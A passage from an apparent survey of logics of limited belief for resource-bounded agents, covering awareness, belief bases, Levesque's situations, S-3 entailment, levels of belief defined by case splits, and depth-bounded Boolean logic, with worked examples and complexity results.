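- The agent explicitly believes φ if φ is true in every world it considers possible and φ is in A.

Without further conditions, A can be any set of sentences. One natural condition is that an agent that is aware of a sentence is also aware of its parts. The garage agent is aware of its own KB, which contains ¬p ∨ r, so under this condition it is also aware of r. Since it implicitly believes r, it then explicitly believes r without needing a case split. Giordani notes in *A suitable semantics for implicit and explicit belief* that awareness of parts makes explicit belief closed under implication, so an agent that explicitly believes φ and "if φ then ψ" must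 also explicitly believe ψ.

Awareness is therefore a reasonable model of attention or vocabulary, but a poor model of the effort of reasoning. Giordani gives the example of someone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic and is trying to find out whether they imply a certain sentence. She must be aware of the sentence to work on it, so if it is a theorem, the definition implies that she already believes it.

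In a second example, Gottlob Frege built his account of arithmetic on an axiom called Law V before Bertrand Russell showed that it leads to a contradiction. Some awareness logics require an agent's implicit beliefs to be consistent, so nobody can explicitly believe Law V. Without that requirement, an agent can explicitly believe Law V, but then it also explicitly believes any plain contradiction it is aware of. Neither description fits Frege, who believed the axiom because he had not yet noticed what followed from it.

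Giordani also objects that implicit beliefs are supposed to be the consequences of explicit ones, but in an awareness logic the modeller first chooses a set of possible worlds, and nothing connects that set to the sentences the agent holds. An agent may therefore implicitly believe an atom that is unrelated to any of its explicit beliefs. Giordani instead starts with a database of explicit beliefs and defines an implicit belief as a sentence that is true in every world where the whole database is true.

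### Belief bases and steps of inference

Lorini (2018), in *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases*, takes the same starting point for groups of agents. Each agent has a belief base and explicitly believes exactly the sentences in it. The agent considers a world possible if every sentence in the base is true there. The agents also share a common ground, information that they all take for granted and may use to draw conclusions. Suppose two agents each have "Ann took the car" in their bases, and their common ground includes "if Ann took the car, the garage is empty". Both then believe implicitly, but not explicitly, that the garage is empty.

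Awareness can be computed from such a base. In Lorini and Song's *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Awareness*, an agent is aware of a sentence if every atom in the sentence occurs somewhere in the base. The garage agent is then aware of r and implicitly believes it, but doesn't explicitly believe it. Fagin and Halpern's definition rules out this combination, even though it is the natural way to describe someone who understands a question but hasn't yet worked out the answer.

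The next step is to represent the working out. Balbiani, Fernández-Duque and Lorini (2016), in *A Logical Theory of Belief Dynamics for Resource-Bounded Agents*, distinguish explicit beliefs, which an agent has in working memory, from background knowledge in long-term memory. Four mental operations change the explicit beliefs:

- perceiving that φ, which adds φ
- forgetting φ, which removes it
- combining two beliefs φ and ψ into φ ∧ ψ
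- inferring ψ from φ, which succeeds if the agent believes φ and its background knowledge includes "if φ then ψ"

In their example, two robots look after a person who signals with a coloured light. Red means "I need help" and green means "I am resting". Both robots know the code for red, but only one knows the code for green. When the light turns red, both come to believe that it is red, but neither believes that the person needs help until it performs the inference. If the light turns green instead, the corresponding inference leads the robot that knows the code for green to believe that the person is resting, but doesn't change the other robot's beliefs.

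The logic describes the order of events well, but its step count is a poor measure of effort. Balbiani and colleagues assume that background knowledge is logically omniscient, so it includes every valid "if … then" sentence. The garage agent can combine its three clauses into one conjunction and infer r in a single step, because "if the whole KB is true, then r" is valid. An agent could infer any consequence of any KB the same way, even a consequence that would take a SAT solver years to confirm.

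Lorini and Romero (2019), in *Decision Procedures for Epistemic Logic Exploiting Belief Bases*, extended Lorini's logic to belief change caused by actions that some agents perceive and others do not. Dynamic epistemic logic, the standard approach to such cases, duplicates the model for each private message, with one copy for the agents who received it and one for everyone else, so the model grows exponentially with the number of messages. With belief bases, only the bases of the agents who perceived the action need to be edited.

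For most of these logics, researchers have determined how hard it is to check that a description of agents' beliefs is satisfiable, that is, that some set of agents could fit it:

| Logic | Complexity of satisfiability |
|---|---|
| Unconstrained awareness or algorithmic knowledge, one agent (Halpern and Pucella) | NP-complete |
| Belief bases, several agents (Lorini) | PSPACE-complete |
| Belief bases with awareness (Lorini and Song) | PSPACE-complete |
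| Belief bases with actions (Lorini and Romero) | in PSPACE |
| Working memory without operations, one agent (Balbiani and colleagues) | NP-complete |
| Working memory without operations, several agents (Balbiani and colleagues) | PSPACE-complete |
| Working memory with operations (Balbiani and colleagues) | decidable, conjectured to be in PSPACE |

The result for unconstrained awareness holds because, with no conditions on what an agent knows, "the agent knows φ" behaves like a new atom, unconnected to φ. Only ordinary propositional reasoning remains.

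These results measure the work of someone reasoning about the agents, such as a designer checking a specification. The agents themselves face a different task. An agent with a belief base can check an explicit belief by looking it up, but it has to solve the full entailment problem to check an implicit one. Belief bases thus separate beliefs that are easy to check from those that are hard very clearly, but they count only what the agent has already stored as easy.

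### Does the order of a disjunction matter?

Levesque objected in 1984 that sentence-based accounts of belief draw distinctions that are too fine. On these accounts, an agent believes something when a certain sentence is in a set, and the set may contain α ∨ β but not β ∨ α. An agent could then believe that Ann or Bob took the car without believing that Bob or Ann did. It seems wrong for an account of belief to depend on the order of the two names, which is only a matter of notation.

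A designer can stop the order of a disjunction from affecting explicit belief by giving one of Konolige's agents a rule that swaps the two sides, or by requiring that awareness ignore order. Order also makes no difference if the awareness set A contains every sentence built from a given set of atoms. But α ∧ α and α raise the same problem, as do many other pairs, so the designer still needs some principle for deciding which pairs to treat as the same belief.

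Another reply is that semantic accounts can have the same defect. Halpern and Pucella compare awareness and algorithmic knowledge with two other approaches, one that lists what the agent knows and one that uses impossible worlds, in which the laws of logic may fail. They report a theorem that for any finite set of sentences, each of the four approaches can model an agent that knows exactly those sentences. For impossible worlds, the proof uses an agent that considers only one world possible, where exactly those sentences are true. Such a world can make α ∨ β true and β ∨ α false. The theorem assumes that an agent need not consider any ordinary, logically possible world. If it must consider at least one, its beliefs have to be consistent, but it may still believe α ∨ β without believing β ∨ α.

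Replacing sentences with worlds therefore does not by itself meet Levesque's objection. Levesque also had to specify what "or" means in the unusual worlds. Balbiani and colleagues avoid the problem by identifying an explicit belief with the set of worlds in which it is true. This makes α ∨ β and β ∨ α the same belief. But it also equates any other sentences that are true in the same worlds, however hard the equivalence is to recognise, so an agent that believes one valid sentence believes every valid sentence.

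### Situations

Levesque's own logic evaluates sentences in situations. A possible world makes each atom either true or false. A situation settles truth and falsity separately, so an atom may be true, false, both or neither. Longer sentences get their values from their parts:

- ¬α is true if α is false, and false if α is true.
- α ∧ β is true if α and β are both true, and false if at least one of them is false.
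- α ∨ β is true if at least one of α and β is true, and false if both are false.

These rules have the same form as the ordinary ones, but "false" no longer means "not true". If p is neither true nor false, then p ∨ ¬p is not true. If p is both, then p ∧ ¬p is both true and false.

An agent explicitly believes a sentence if it is true in every situation the agent considers possible. The agent implicitly believes a sentence if it is true in every possible world that agrees with at least one of those situations. A world agrees with a situation if it preserves every value the situation assigns and fills in any missing ones, so no world agrees with a situation in which an atom is both true and false. Filling in missing values never makes a true sentence untrue, so every explicit belief is also an implicit one.

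With this definition, an agent does not have to believe every valid sentence, and it can believe both p and ¬p without believing everything. The order of the parts of a disjunction makes no difference, since the rule for "or" is symmetric.

Suppose that the garage KB is all the agent has to go on, so that it considers every situation in which the three clauses are true. One of these situations assigns the following values:

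- p ("Ann took the car") is both true and false.
- q ("Bob took the car") is false.
- r ("the garage is empty") is false.

The clause p ∨ q is true because p is true. The clause ¬p ∨ r is true because p is also false, and ¬q ∨ r is true because q is false. All three clauses are true and r is not, so the agent does not explicitly believe r.

Every situation that blocks r has a conflict of this kind. When r is not true, the two "if" clauses require both p and q to be false, while p ∨ q requires at least one of them to be true. No possible world agrees with such a situation, so the agent still implicitly believes r.

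Adding the neighbour's report, p, to the KB does not help this agent, because the same situation still makes every stored sentence true and r is still not true there. The agent therefore does not conclude r, although a single unit propagation would derive it. It explicitly believes only the weaker sentence (p ∧ ¬p) ∨ r, which can be read as "either my information about Ann is in conflict or the garage is empty".

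### When the agent can compute its explicit beliefs

Levesque proved, as Theorem 1 of his paper, that explicitly believing α guarantees explicitly believing β exactly when α tautologically entails β, which means that β is true in every situation where α is true. Tautological entailment was already known from the relevance logic of Alan Anderson and Nuel Belnap, which rejects the classical principle that a contradiction entails everything. A designer can therefore determine what an agent explicitly believes without knowing anything about its program.

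His Theorem 3 concerns the cost. If the KB has size m and the query has size n, and both are in CNF, the agent can decide in O(mn) time whether it explicitly believes the query. It only has to compare clauses:

- The agent believes the query exactly when every clause of the query contains all the literals of some clause in the KB.

The condition is sufficient. If the KB contains p ∨ q, then p ∨ q is true in every situation the agent considers, and therefore so is p ∨ q ∨ r.

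The condition is necessary. If some query clause does not contain any KB clause, there is a situation in which a literal is true exactly when it does not appear in that query clause, because situations settle p and ¬p independently. Every KB clause has at least one literal that the query clause lacks, so every KB clause is true in this situation. None of the query clause's literals is true, so the query is not true. For the query r, the situation makes p and q each both true and false, and makes r false but not true, so it is another situation that blocks r.

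The test is fast because it never uses one clause to simplify another. The agent can weaken a stored clause by adding literals, and it can join several such results with "and". This is enough to recall stored information but not to do most deduction.

Deciding explicit belief becomes harder when the query is not in CNF. Suppose an agent stores p ∨ ¬p, q ∨ ¬q and so on for each atom, and the query is a disjunction of conjunctions such as (p ∧ q) ∨ (p ∧ ¬q) ∨ ¬p. The KB rules out situations in which an atom has no value, but still allows those in which an atom has both values. Giving an atom a second value never makes such a query untrue, so these situations can provide a counterexample only if some ordinary truth-table row does. The agent therefore explicitly believes the query exactly when the query is true in every row of its truth table.

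Deciding whether a disjunction of conjunctions is true in every row of its truth table is coNP-complete, so explicit belief is coNP-hard for arbitrary sentences. It is also in coNP, because one situation is enough to prove that an agent does not believe a sentence. Converting a query to CNF preserves its truth value in every situation, so an agent whose KB is in CNF can still use the clause comparison when its queries are short.

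This result supports Moshe Vardi's 1986 objection that Levesque's agents are still perfect reasoners, but in relevance logic. There is no obvious reason why a real agent should find every tautological entailment if it can't find every classical one. However, Levesque's result does identify a large class of KBs and queries for which an agent can find every tautological entailment.

### What could "both true and false" mean?

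Situations have also met the philosophical objection that it is hard to see what an agent has in mind when it considers it possible that Ann both took the car and did not. In *Levesque - belief and awareness*, Wooldridge (1994) lists several criticisms of the logic that he attributes to Han Reichgelt. One is that the notion of a situation is "if anything, more mysterious" than that of a possible world. Another is that the logic lacked quantifiers, which Gerhard Lakemeyer has since added.

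One answer is that the values in a situation record information about an atom, and this information may be wrong. Belnap suggested in the 1970s that a computer should mark a sentence as "told true", "told false", both or neither. If one neighbour says that Ann took the car and another says that she didn't, "both" correctly describes what the computer has been told. This explains the four values but fits the garage example less well, because nobody has given the agent conflicting reports about Ann. The agent fails to believe r only because it treats such a conflict as possible.

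A more modest reading needs no contradictory situations. We can replace ¬p with a new atom p′, do the same for q and r, and treat each new atom as unrelated to the original. The garage KB becomes p ∨ q, p′ ∨ r and q′ ∨ r. An ordinary truth table for these atoms has a row in which p, p′ and q′ are true and r is false, so the new KB does not classically entail r. This row corresponds to the situation that blocked r. On this reading, "both true and false" means only that the agent hasn't compared an atom with its negation.

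This seems the better answer, since it explains the formal results and requires no strange objects. It also shows that unusual situations are safe because they add possible counterexamples, which can stop an agent from drawing a valid conclusion but can't lead it to an invalid one. It doesn't explain why an agent should never compare p with ¬p, even when the comparison takes a single step.

### Choosing which atoms behave classically

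In Marco Schaerf and Marco Cadoli's S-3 entailment, a designer or program picks a set S of atoms. Each atom in S is either true or false, as in classical logic, while an atom outside S can be true, false, or both. The KB S-3 entails a query if the query is true whenever the whole KB is true under these rules.

When S contains every atom, S-3 entailment is ordinary entailment. Finger and Wassermann's *Expressivity and Control in Limited Reasoning* says that S-3 entailment corresponds to Levesque's explicit belief when S is empty. The match is not quite exact, because Levesque also allows atoms to be neither true nor false. For a KB and query in CNF, the two differ only on query clauses that contain an atom and its negation, which S-3 entailment always accepts.

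For the garage KB and the query r, the smallest set that works is S = {p, q}:

| S | Does r follow? | Values that block r |
|---|---|---|
| empty | no | p both, q false, r false |
| {p} | no | p false, q both, r false |
| {q} | no | p both, q false, r false |
| {p, q} | yes | none |

Both p and q must be in S because S-3 entailment, unlike unit propagation, allows even a single-step deduction only if the atom it eliminates is in S. With S = {p}, the agent can consider the case in which Ann did not take the car and conclude q. But it can't then derive r from q and ¬q ∨ r, because q is not in S and so q and ¬q can both be true.

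Schaerf and Cadoli proved that an agent can decide S-3 entailment from a set of clauses in time proportional to

$$|KB| \cdot |\text{query}| \cdot 2^{|S|}.$$

The exponential factor depends only on the number of atoms in S, because the agent can consider each way of making those atoms true or false. In each case, it removes the clauses that are true, deletes the literals that are false, and applies Levesque's clause comparison to what is left. With S = {p, q}, there are four cases. In three of them, the remaining clauses include r. In the fourth, where p and q are both false, the clause p ∨ q has no literals left, so the case is impossible.

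Finger and Wassermann illustrate the saving with a student who has to answer the exam question "Do cows have molar teeth?" The relevant part of his KB includes these statements:

- Cows eat grass.
- Animals that eat grass are mammals.
- Animals that eat grass do not have canine teeth.
- Mammals have canine teeth or molar teeth.

The KB also contains clauses about dogs, carnivores and vertebrates. It has nine atoms in total, so a truth table would have 512 rows. The answer follows with S = {grass-eater, mammal, canine-teeth}, which gives only eight cases.

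An agent can start with a small S and add atoms while it has time. If the query follows for one choice of S, it also follows for every superset and in classical logic, so the agent can stop at the first "yes". Deciding which atoms to add is difficult. Finger and Wassermann observe that Schaerf and Cadoli gave no general method for this, and propose adding an atom whenever a resolution step needs it. In the garage example, resolving p ∨ q with ¬p ∨ r adds p to S, and resolving the result with ¬q ∨ r adds q.

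Finger and Wassermann also extended S-3 entailment from clauses to full propositional logic. In their version, "if p then r" is no longer equivalent to ¬p ∨ r when p is outside S, and an agent can always conclude r from p and "if p then r". Answering the exam question then requires only S = {grass-eater}. If we write the garage KB's two conditionals in this form, r follows even when S is empty.

The drawback is that S no longer controls computation time. An agent can express ¬p as "if p then f", where f is a new atom that stands for a contradiction. It can rewrite any set of clauses this way, and the rewritten set entails f exactly when the original is unsatisfiable. The agent can therefore face a coNP-complete problem even when S is empty. Finger and Wassermann describe this as a trade-off between expressivity and control, and they restore control by requiring atoms to be in S before the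 agent can use conditionals that depend on them.

If an agent fails to derive a query under S-3 entailment, it can't conclude that the query doesn't follow from the KB, since a larger S might allow the derivation. Schaerf and Cadoli therefore defined S-1 entailment, which gives reliable negative answers. Atoms in S again behave classically, but for an atom outside S, neither the atom nor its negation counts as true, so only atoms in S can help make a clause true. If the agent can make every KB clause true this way without making the query true, the query does not follow in classical logic.

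If the query is p, "Ann took the car", and S = {q, r}, then making q and r true satisfies all three clauses, and p does not count as true, so the KB doesn't entail p. The agent finds this counterexample without considering whether Ann took the car. With S = {q}, it would learn nothing, because it could not satisfy ¬p ∨ r.

Cadoli and Schaerf (1994), in *Approximate Inference in Default Logic and Circumscription*, applied the same method to two forms of reasoning with exceptions. One sequence of approximations is always sound and the other is always complete, and both get closer to the original relation as S grows, until they reach it. An agent can run the two side by side and stop when either gives a reliable answer. But for some queries, neither does so until S contains most of the atoms, and by then the factor 2^|S| is close to the size of the full truth table.

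## Belief in levels, measured by case splits

Levesque's agents cannot perform even a single step of unit propagation, yet deciding whether they believe a query can be coNP-hard when the query is not in CNF. *A Logic of Limited Belief for Reasoning with Disjunctive Information* (Liu, Lakemeyer and Levesque, 2004) traced both faults to the treatment of disjunction.

Disjunctions serve two purposes in a KB. The garage agent uses ¬p ∨ r as a rule, so if it learns that Ann took the car, it can conclude that the garage is empty. It uses p ∨ q to record incomplete knowledge, and it has to consider both drivers to conclude anything from that clause. Following rules takes only unit propagation, which is fast. Incomplete knowledge produces the combinations of cases that make reasoning slow, even in puzzles whose clauses contain no negation.

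Liu and colleagues therefore limited only case splits and let the agent use unit propagation freely. They replaced the single belief operator with a family B₀, B₁, B₂ and so on, where Bₖφ means that the agent believes φ at level k. At level 0 the agent uses only unit propagation, and each further level allows one more nested case split. Whoever poses the query chooses k. In a procedure that Lakemeyer and Levesque had proposed in 2002, the form of the query fixed the depth of splitting, so the person asking could not adjust the effort spent on a given query.

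### Three grounds for belief

The logic represents the agent's explicit beliefs by a setup, a possibly infinite set of clauses without variables. For a setup s, UP(s) is s together with every clause that unit propagation produces from it. The agent believes φ at level k if at least one of these conditions holds:

- Subsume: k is 0, φ is a clause, and UP(s) contains φ or a shorter clause made up of some of φ's literals.
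- Reduce: φ is not a clause, and the agent has suitable beliefs about its parts at level k. For "α and β" it must believe both parts, and for "α or β" at least one. For "every x" it must believe all the instances, and for "some x" at least one.
- Split: k is at least 1, and s contains a clause such that, whichever of its literals the agent adds to s, it then believes φ at level k − 1.

In symbols, with ℓ for a literal, the last condition is:

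$$s \models B_k\varphi \ \text{ if, for some clause } c \in s,\ \ s \cup \{\ell\} \models B_{k-1}\varphi \ \text{ for every } \ell \in c.$$

In the garage example, the setup is the KB itself. Unit propagation adds nothing to it, and r is not among its clauses, so the agent does not believe r at level 0. At level 1 it can split on p ∨ q. Adding either p or q gives r, so the agent believes r at level 1. Splitting on either of the other clauses also works. With ¬p ∨ r, for instance, the case ¬p yields q and then r, and the other case is r itself. Once the neighbour's report adds p to the setup, the agent believes r at level 0.

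All three conditions are classically sound, so an agent with a true KB never acquires a false belief by raising k. Raising k or adding clauses to the setup also never makes the agent lose a belief.

### What the level counts

The level limits how deeply splits nest, but not their total number. An agent believes a conjunction at level k exactly when it believes each conjunct at level k, so it may use k nested splits on one conjunct and another k on the next.

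Splits do add up when one conclusion depends on another. Consider four clauses:

- a ∨ c and ¬a ∨ c
- b ∨ ¬c ∨ d and ¬b ∨ ¬c ∨ d

One split gives c, and one split gives "if c then d". But the agent does not believe d at level 1, because it needs the split on b inside the split that established c. Beliefs at a fixed level above 0 are thus not closed under modus ponens, the rule that derives d from c and "if c then d". Liu and colleagues proved a weaker law, in which the levels add:

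$$B_i\,\ell \,\wedge\, B_j(\neg \ell \vee c) \ \supset\ B_{i+j}\,c$$

The wording of a query can also change its level. Suppose the agent looks into the garage and stores r. At level 0, it believes r ∧ (p ∨ q), that the garage is empty and Ann or Bob took the car. It does not yet believe the equivalent sentence (r ∧ p) ∨ (r ∧ q). Because this disjunction is not a clause, the agent would have to believe one of its two sides, and it doesn't know which of them took the car. After one split on p ∨ q, it believes this sentence too. Liu and colleagues accepted this limitation because an agent that could always multiply out disjunctions without splitting would again have to work through all the combinations.

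### Proper⁺ knowledge bases

An agent can't store an infinite setup, but it can store a finite KB that describes one. Lakemeyer and Levesque's proper⁺ KBs, from 2002, do this by extending proper KBs from literals to clauses. Each sentence has the form ∀(e ⊃ c), where c is a clause and e is a condition on equality, as in this example:

$$\forall x\,(x \neq \mathit{parcel40} \supset \neg \mathit{Fragile}(x) \vee \mathit{Insured}(x))$$

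This sentence means that every fragile parcel other than parcel 40 is insured. A proper⁺ KB can also contain "parcel 40 or parcel 41 is fragile", but the designer still cannot say that some parcel is fragile without naming it.

Replacing the variables with names in every way that satisfies the conditions gives a setup. Liu and colleagues proved that this is the only setup the agent has to examine, because any other setup in which it believes the KB supports at least the same beliefs. They illustrated the levels with a small KB about which people are compatible:

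1. If one person is compatible with another, the reverse also holds.
2. Everyone is compatible with Ann or Bob.
3. Bob is not compatible with Fred.
4. Carol is compatible with Eve or Fred.
5. Dan is compatible with everyone, except possibly Bob and Carol.
6. Eve is incompatible with Ann or with Fred.

| Query | Lowest level | How the agent reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Fred is compatible with Ann | 0 | Sentences 1 and 3 rule out Bob, so 2 leaves Ann |
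| Everyone is compatible with someone | 1 | Separate splits on 2 for Bob and for Carol |
| Someone is compatible with two people who are incompatible with each other | 1 | Split on 6, with Dan as the someone |
| At least two people are compatible with Carol | 2 | Split on 2, then on 4 |

The second query requires one split for Bob and another for Carol. Neither split depends on the other, so level 1 is enough. For the last query, the agent has to know the outcomes of both splits at once before it can identify two people.

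For any fixed k, an agent with a propositional proper⁺ KB can answer queries in polynomial time. It tries the stored clauses one at a time, assumes each of the clause's literals in turn, and repeats this to depth k before applying unit propagation.

With quantifiers, the problem is decidable. The setup may be infinite, but people whom neither the KB nor the query mentions are interchangeable, so a few invented names can stand in for all of them. The number needed depends on how many variables a sentence contains. If n names are relevant, a sentence with k variables can have up to nᵏ instances.

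Liu and Levesque, in *Tractable Reasoning in First-Order Knowledge Bases with Disjunctive Information*, proved in 2005 that limiting the number of variables in the KB and the query restores tractability. The limit is less strict than it looks because a sentence can reuse a variable. For example, "There is a path of 50 steps from a to b" needs only two variables, used alternately for the points along the path, whereas "There are 50 people who all know each other" needs 50.

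### From clauses to literals

If a propositional query follows from the KB, the agent should ideally believe it at some level, however high. Liu and colleagues could guarantee this eventual completeness only for queries in a certain normal form. The agent splits only on stored clauses, so once it has split on every clause with more than one literal, it has nothing left to split on. If the KB contains only p, the agent never comes to believe (p ∧ q) ∨ (p ∧ ¬q), because assuming p adds no information about q. Levesque's procedure for proper KBs also fails on this query.

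Lakemeyer and Levesque (2014), in *Decidable Reasoning in a Fragment of the Epistemic Situation Calculus*, removed the restriction by letting the agent split on any literal, whether or not a stored clause contains it. Assuming first q and then ¬q makes one side of the query true in each case, so the agent believes the query at level 1. It also believes p ∨ ¬p at level 1, even with an empty KB. Every propositional consequence now has a level, because the agent can split on every atom in the KB and the query if necessary.

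The guarantee does not extend to quantifiers. One of the valid sentences from the opening section, "there is someone such that, if that person took the car, everyone did", is not believed at any level when the KB is empty. After any finite number of splits, there remains a case in which everyone the agent has considered took the car. Since the agent knows nothing about the others, it cannot identify a particular person as the "someone".

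Lakemeyer and Levesque also added actions. In their example, a robot knows that it is two or three units from a wall and moves one unit forward. It believes at level 1, but not at level 0, that it is now one or two units away, because it has to consider each starting distance separately. If it then takes a sonar reading, the result enters the setup as a literal.

All these logics still represent explicit beliefs by clauses. Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque (2015), in *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents*, objected that this has no "philosophical or psychological motivation". Suppose an agent is told (p ∧ q) ∨ (r ∧ s), where s is another atom. If it converts this sentence to clauses, it stores p ∨ r, p ∨ s, q ∨ r and q ∨ s, and then needs two nested splits to recover what it was told.

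Klassen and colleagues instead represent each piece of information by a set of partial truth assignments. The sentence (p ∧ q) ∨ (r ∧ s) has two, one that makes p and q true and another that makes r and s true. Both make the sentence true, so the agent believes it at level 0 without believing either disjunct. A piece of information with only one assignment eliminates conflicting assignments from the others, which generalises unit propagation. Higher levels split on atoms. This account of explicit belief is more natural, but it covers only propositional sentences.

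Another extension covers conditional beliefs. In *Decidable Reasoning in a First-Order Logic of Limited Conditional Belief*, Schwering and Lakemeyer imagine a host who believes that a dinner guest is Italian or a vegetarian, that she is presumably Australian if she is not Italian, and that Australians usually eat kangaroo. If the host supposes that the guest is not Italian, ordinary deduction yields a contradiction, since she would be a vegetarian who eats kangaroo. The host should instead give up the most plausible scenarios, in all of which the guest is Italian, and turn to the next most plausible, in which she is an Australian who eats kangaroo.

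To reason this way, an agent must establish that "she is not Italian" is consistent with a set of scenarios. A limited reasoner that finds no contradiction can't conclude that there is none. Schwering and Lakemeyer therefore added a second limited semantics, which is complete but unsound. If a sentence does not follow under this semantics, it does not follow classically either, so its negation is consistent. Schaerf and Cadoli's S-1 entailment gives reliable negative answers in a similar way.

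### Sally's father

Some incomplete knowledge concerns the identity of a person. Schwering (2017), in *A Reasoning System for a First-Order Logic of Limited Belief*, gives the example "I don't know who Sally's father is, but I know he's rich". Suppose that the agent stores two sentences:

- fatherOf(Sally) = Frank ∨ fatherOf(Sally) = Fred
- ∀x (fatherOf(Sally) ≠ x ∨ Rich(x))

The query is whether Frank or Fred is rich. At level 0, the agent does not believe it. At level 1, it may choose a term, here fatherOf(Sally), and consider every value that the term could have:

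- If the father is Frank, unit propagation gives Rich(Frank).
- If he is Fred, it gives Rich(Fred).
- If he is anyone else, the first stored sentence is false, so the case is impossible.

There are infinitely many possible fathers, but the agent can again let a few names represent everyone it has no information about.

With only two candidates, a split on the literal "Sally's father is Frank" would have been enough. With three, that split leaves two candidates in the negative case, so the agent needs a second level, and another for each additional candidate. A split on a stored clause covers any number of candidates at once, but only if the KB lists them all in that clause. Schwering's agent can cover them all in one level without such a clause, although each split may have many more branches.

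Schwering added an operator for what the agent considers possible at level k, so that the logic can express that the agent doesn't know who the father is. The agent shows that the father might not be Frank by setting the father to Fred and checking that no obvious conflict results. Schwering implemented the logic in a program, Limbo, and tested it on Sudoku and Minesweeper.

### Two earlier systems

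Mukesh Dalal had already built a hierarchy on unit propagation in 1996. In his system, the agent tests whether a clause follows by assuming that all its literals are false and looking for a contradiction. In the garage example, unit propagation finds a contradiction as soon as the agent assumes ¬r, so Dalal's agent believes r at level 0. Unlike in the 2004 logic, assuming the negation of the query does not raise the level.

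At level k, Dalal's agent may also prove clauses of limited size and use them in later steps. Given the four clauses about a, b, c and d, the agent proves c, keeps it, and then proves d, all at level 1. The logic of Liu and colleagues needs level 2 to prove d. But they also found a case in which level 2 of their logic succeeds and level 2 of Dalal's fails, so neither hierarchy is stronger than the other. Dalal's system applies only to propositional clauses.

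In 1998, James Crawford and David Etherington tried to extend this kind of reasoning to all propositional sentences. They used truth tables in which the values of a sentence's parts do not always determine its value. Liu and colleagues objected that almost none of the usual Boolean laws hold in the resulting logic. Marcello D'Agostino later defended the tables and attributed the problem to something else.

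### Actual and virtual information

D'Agostino (2015), in *An Informational View of Classical Logic*, asks which inferences an agent can make with actual information, which it holds and can use in practice. He distinguishes this from virtual information, which the agent temporarily assumes, as when the garage agent supposes that Bob took the car.

In D'Agostino's semantics, a sentence has the value 1 if the agent holds the information that it is true and 0 if it holds the information that it is false. Otherwise, the value is ⊥, for indeterminate. The table for "or" has one unusual entry:

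| ∨ | 1 | 0 | ⊥ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **0** | 1 | 0 | ⊥ |
| **⊥** | 1 | ⊥ | ⊥ or 1 |

When both parts are indeterminate, the disjunction may be indeterminate or true. The garage agent has no information about p or q separately, but it has the information that p ∨ q is true. It has no such information about most other pairs of atoms. No ordinary truth table can represent both situations, because a table must return the same value whenever the parts have the same values. Levesque's procedure for proper KBs, which takes the maximum of the parts, would always return "unknown" here.

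The philosopher W. V. O. Quine had suggested these tables in the 1970s, with an example about "and". Someone who glimpses a small animal may leave open whether it is a mouse and whether it is a chipmunk, but will deny that it is both. The same person may leave open whether it is both a mouse and in the kitchen. Crawford and Etherington found the tables independently and stated, without proof, that they characterise unit resolution.

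A conclusion follows at depth 0 if it has the value 1 whenever all the premises do, for every assignment of values that obeys the tables. D'Agostino proved that a set of simple rules derives exactly these conclusions. Some of the rules introduce a connective and others eliminate one:

- From A, infer A ∨ B.
- From A ∨ B and ¬A, infer B.
- From ¬(A ∧ B) and A, infer ¬B.
- From "if A then B" and ¬B, infer ¬A.

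None of the depth-0 rules involves a temporary assumption, whereas standard natural deduction usually proves "if A then B" by assuming A and deriving B. An agent can still chain several inferences using only these rules. Suppose it holds a, "if a or b, then not c" and "if a and d, then c". It can infer a ∨ b, then ¬c, then ¬(a ∧ d), and finally ¬d.

One additional rule, the principle of bivalence, introduces virtual information. The agent picks a sentence A and opens two branches, one assuming A and the other ¬A. It may accept a conclusion that appears in every branch that contains no contradiction. The depth of a proof is the largest number of such assumptions on any branch. In the garage example, the agent opens branches for p and ¬p and derives r in both, so r has depth 1.

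Crawford and Etherington first converted sentences so that "not" applied only to atoms, for example by replacing ¬(A ∧ B) with ¬A ∨ ¬B. D'Agostino points out that this step is not valid under the tables, because an agent may know that A and B are not both true while the value of ¬A ∨ ¬B remains indeterminate. The conversion therefore produces anomalies, including failures of modus ponens, which disappear when the rules are applied to the unconverted sentences.

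### Why each depth is tractable

An agent that uses the rules instead of the tables can avoid trying exponentially many assignments, because a depth-0 proof never needs a sentence that is not part of a premise or the conclusion. The agent can list all these parts and apply the rules until no more of them receive a value, which takes at most quadratic time. For depth k + 1, it solves two problems of depth k for each sentence on a list of permitted assumptions. The whole search takes polynomial time as long as the list has polynomial length and k is fixed.

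D'Agostino calls this list the virtual space. If it contains only atoms, p ∨ ¬p has depth 1, but replacing p with a complicated sentence may increase the depth. If it contains every part of the premises and conclusion, any sentence of the form A ∨ ¬A has depth 1. A longer list can make some proofs shallower, but it also gives the agent more sentences to try. Whichever list the designer chooses, the agent can eventually split on every atom, so the hierarchy converges to classical logic.

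Marcelo Finger had proposed limiting bivalence in this way in 2004. *Semantics and proof-theory of depth bounded Boolean logics* (D'Agostino, Finger and Gabbay, 2013) gave a general framework that also covers Stålmarck's method, an algorithm that engineers use to verify systems.

D'Agostino argues that the source of difficulty is virtual information, meaning temporary assumptions, and that reasoning by cases is only one form of it. His evidence is the part of intuitionistic logic that contains only "if … then". Deciding what follows there is PSPACE-complete, although the proofs use only temporary assumptions and no case analysis. This is a good reason to prefer the broader notion when comparing logics. The choice makes no practical difference within his own system for classical logic, because the only way to introduce an assumption there is to split into cases.

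### Beyond the first hierarchy

In *M. D’ Agostino, S. Modgil and C. Larese. Depth-Bounded Reasoning. Volume I*, Solares-Rojas (2025) reviews the 2024 book that develops the approach at length. The book compares actual information to the sudoku entries a player can make in ink, and virtual information to those that need a pencil and an eraser. It also applies the approach to argumentation, where standard models assume that agents can construct every possible argument and check that its premises are consistent.

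The book measures depth in two ways, weak and strong. On the weak measure, branches never rejoin, so a later split falls inside an earlier one. On the strong measure, the agent can close a split, keep its conclusion and start another. The proof of d from the four clauses about a, b, c and d has depth 2 on the weak measure but only depth 1 on the strong one, because the agent can establish c before it splits on b.

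The authors also conclude that only depth-0 inferences are analytic, meaning valid purely because of what the logical words mean, and that deeper ones are increasingly synthetic. The tables make this hard to accept without some adjustment. If p and q are both indeterminate, p ∨ q may be true while q ∨ p is indeterminate, so inferring q ∨ p from p ∨ q has depth 1 and would count as synthetic. Levesque objected to this dependence on order in sentence-based accounts of belief. It disappears if the designer treats a disjunction as a set, as Liu and colleagues do with clauses.

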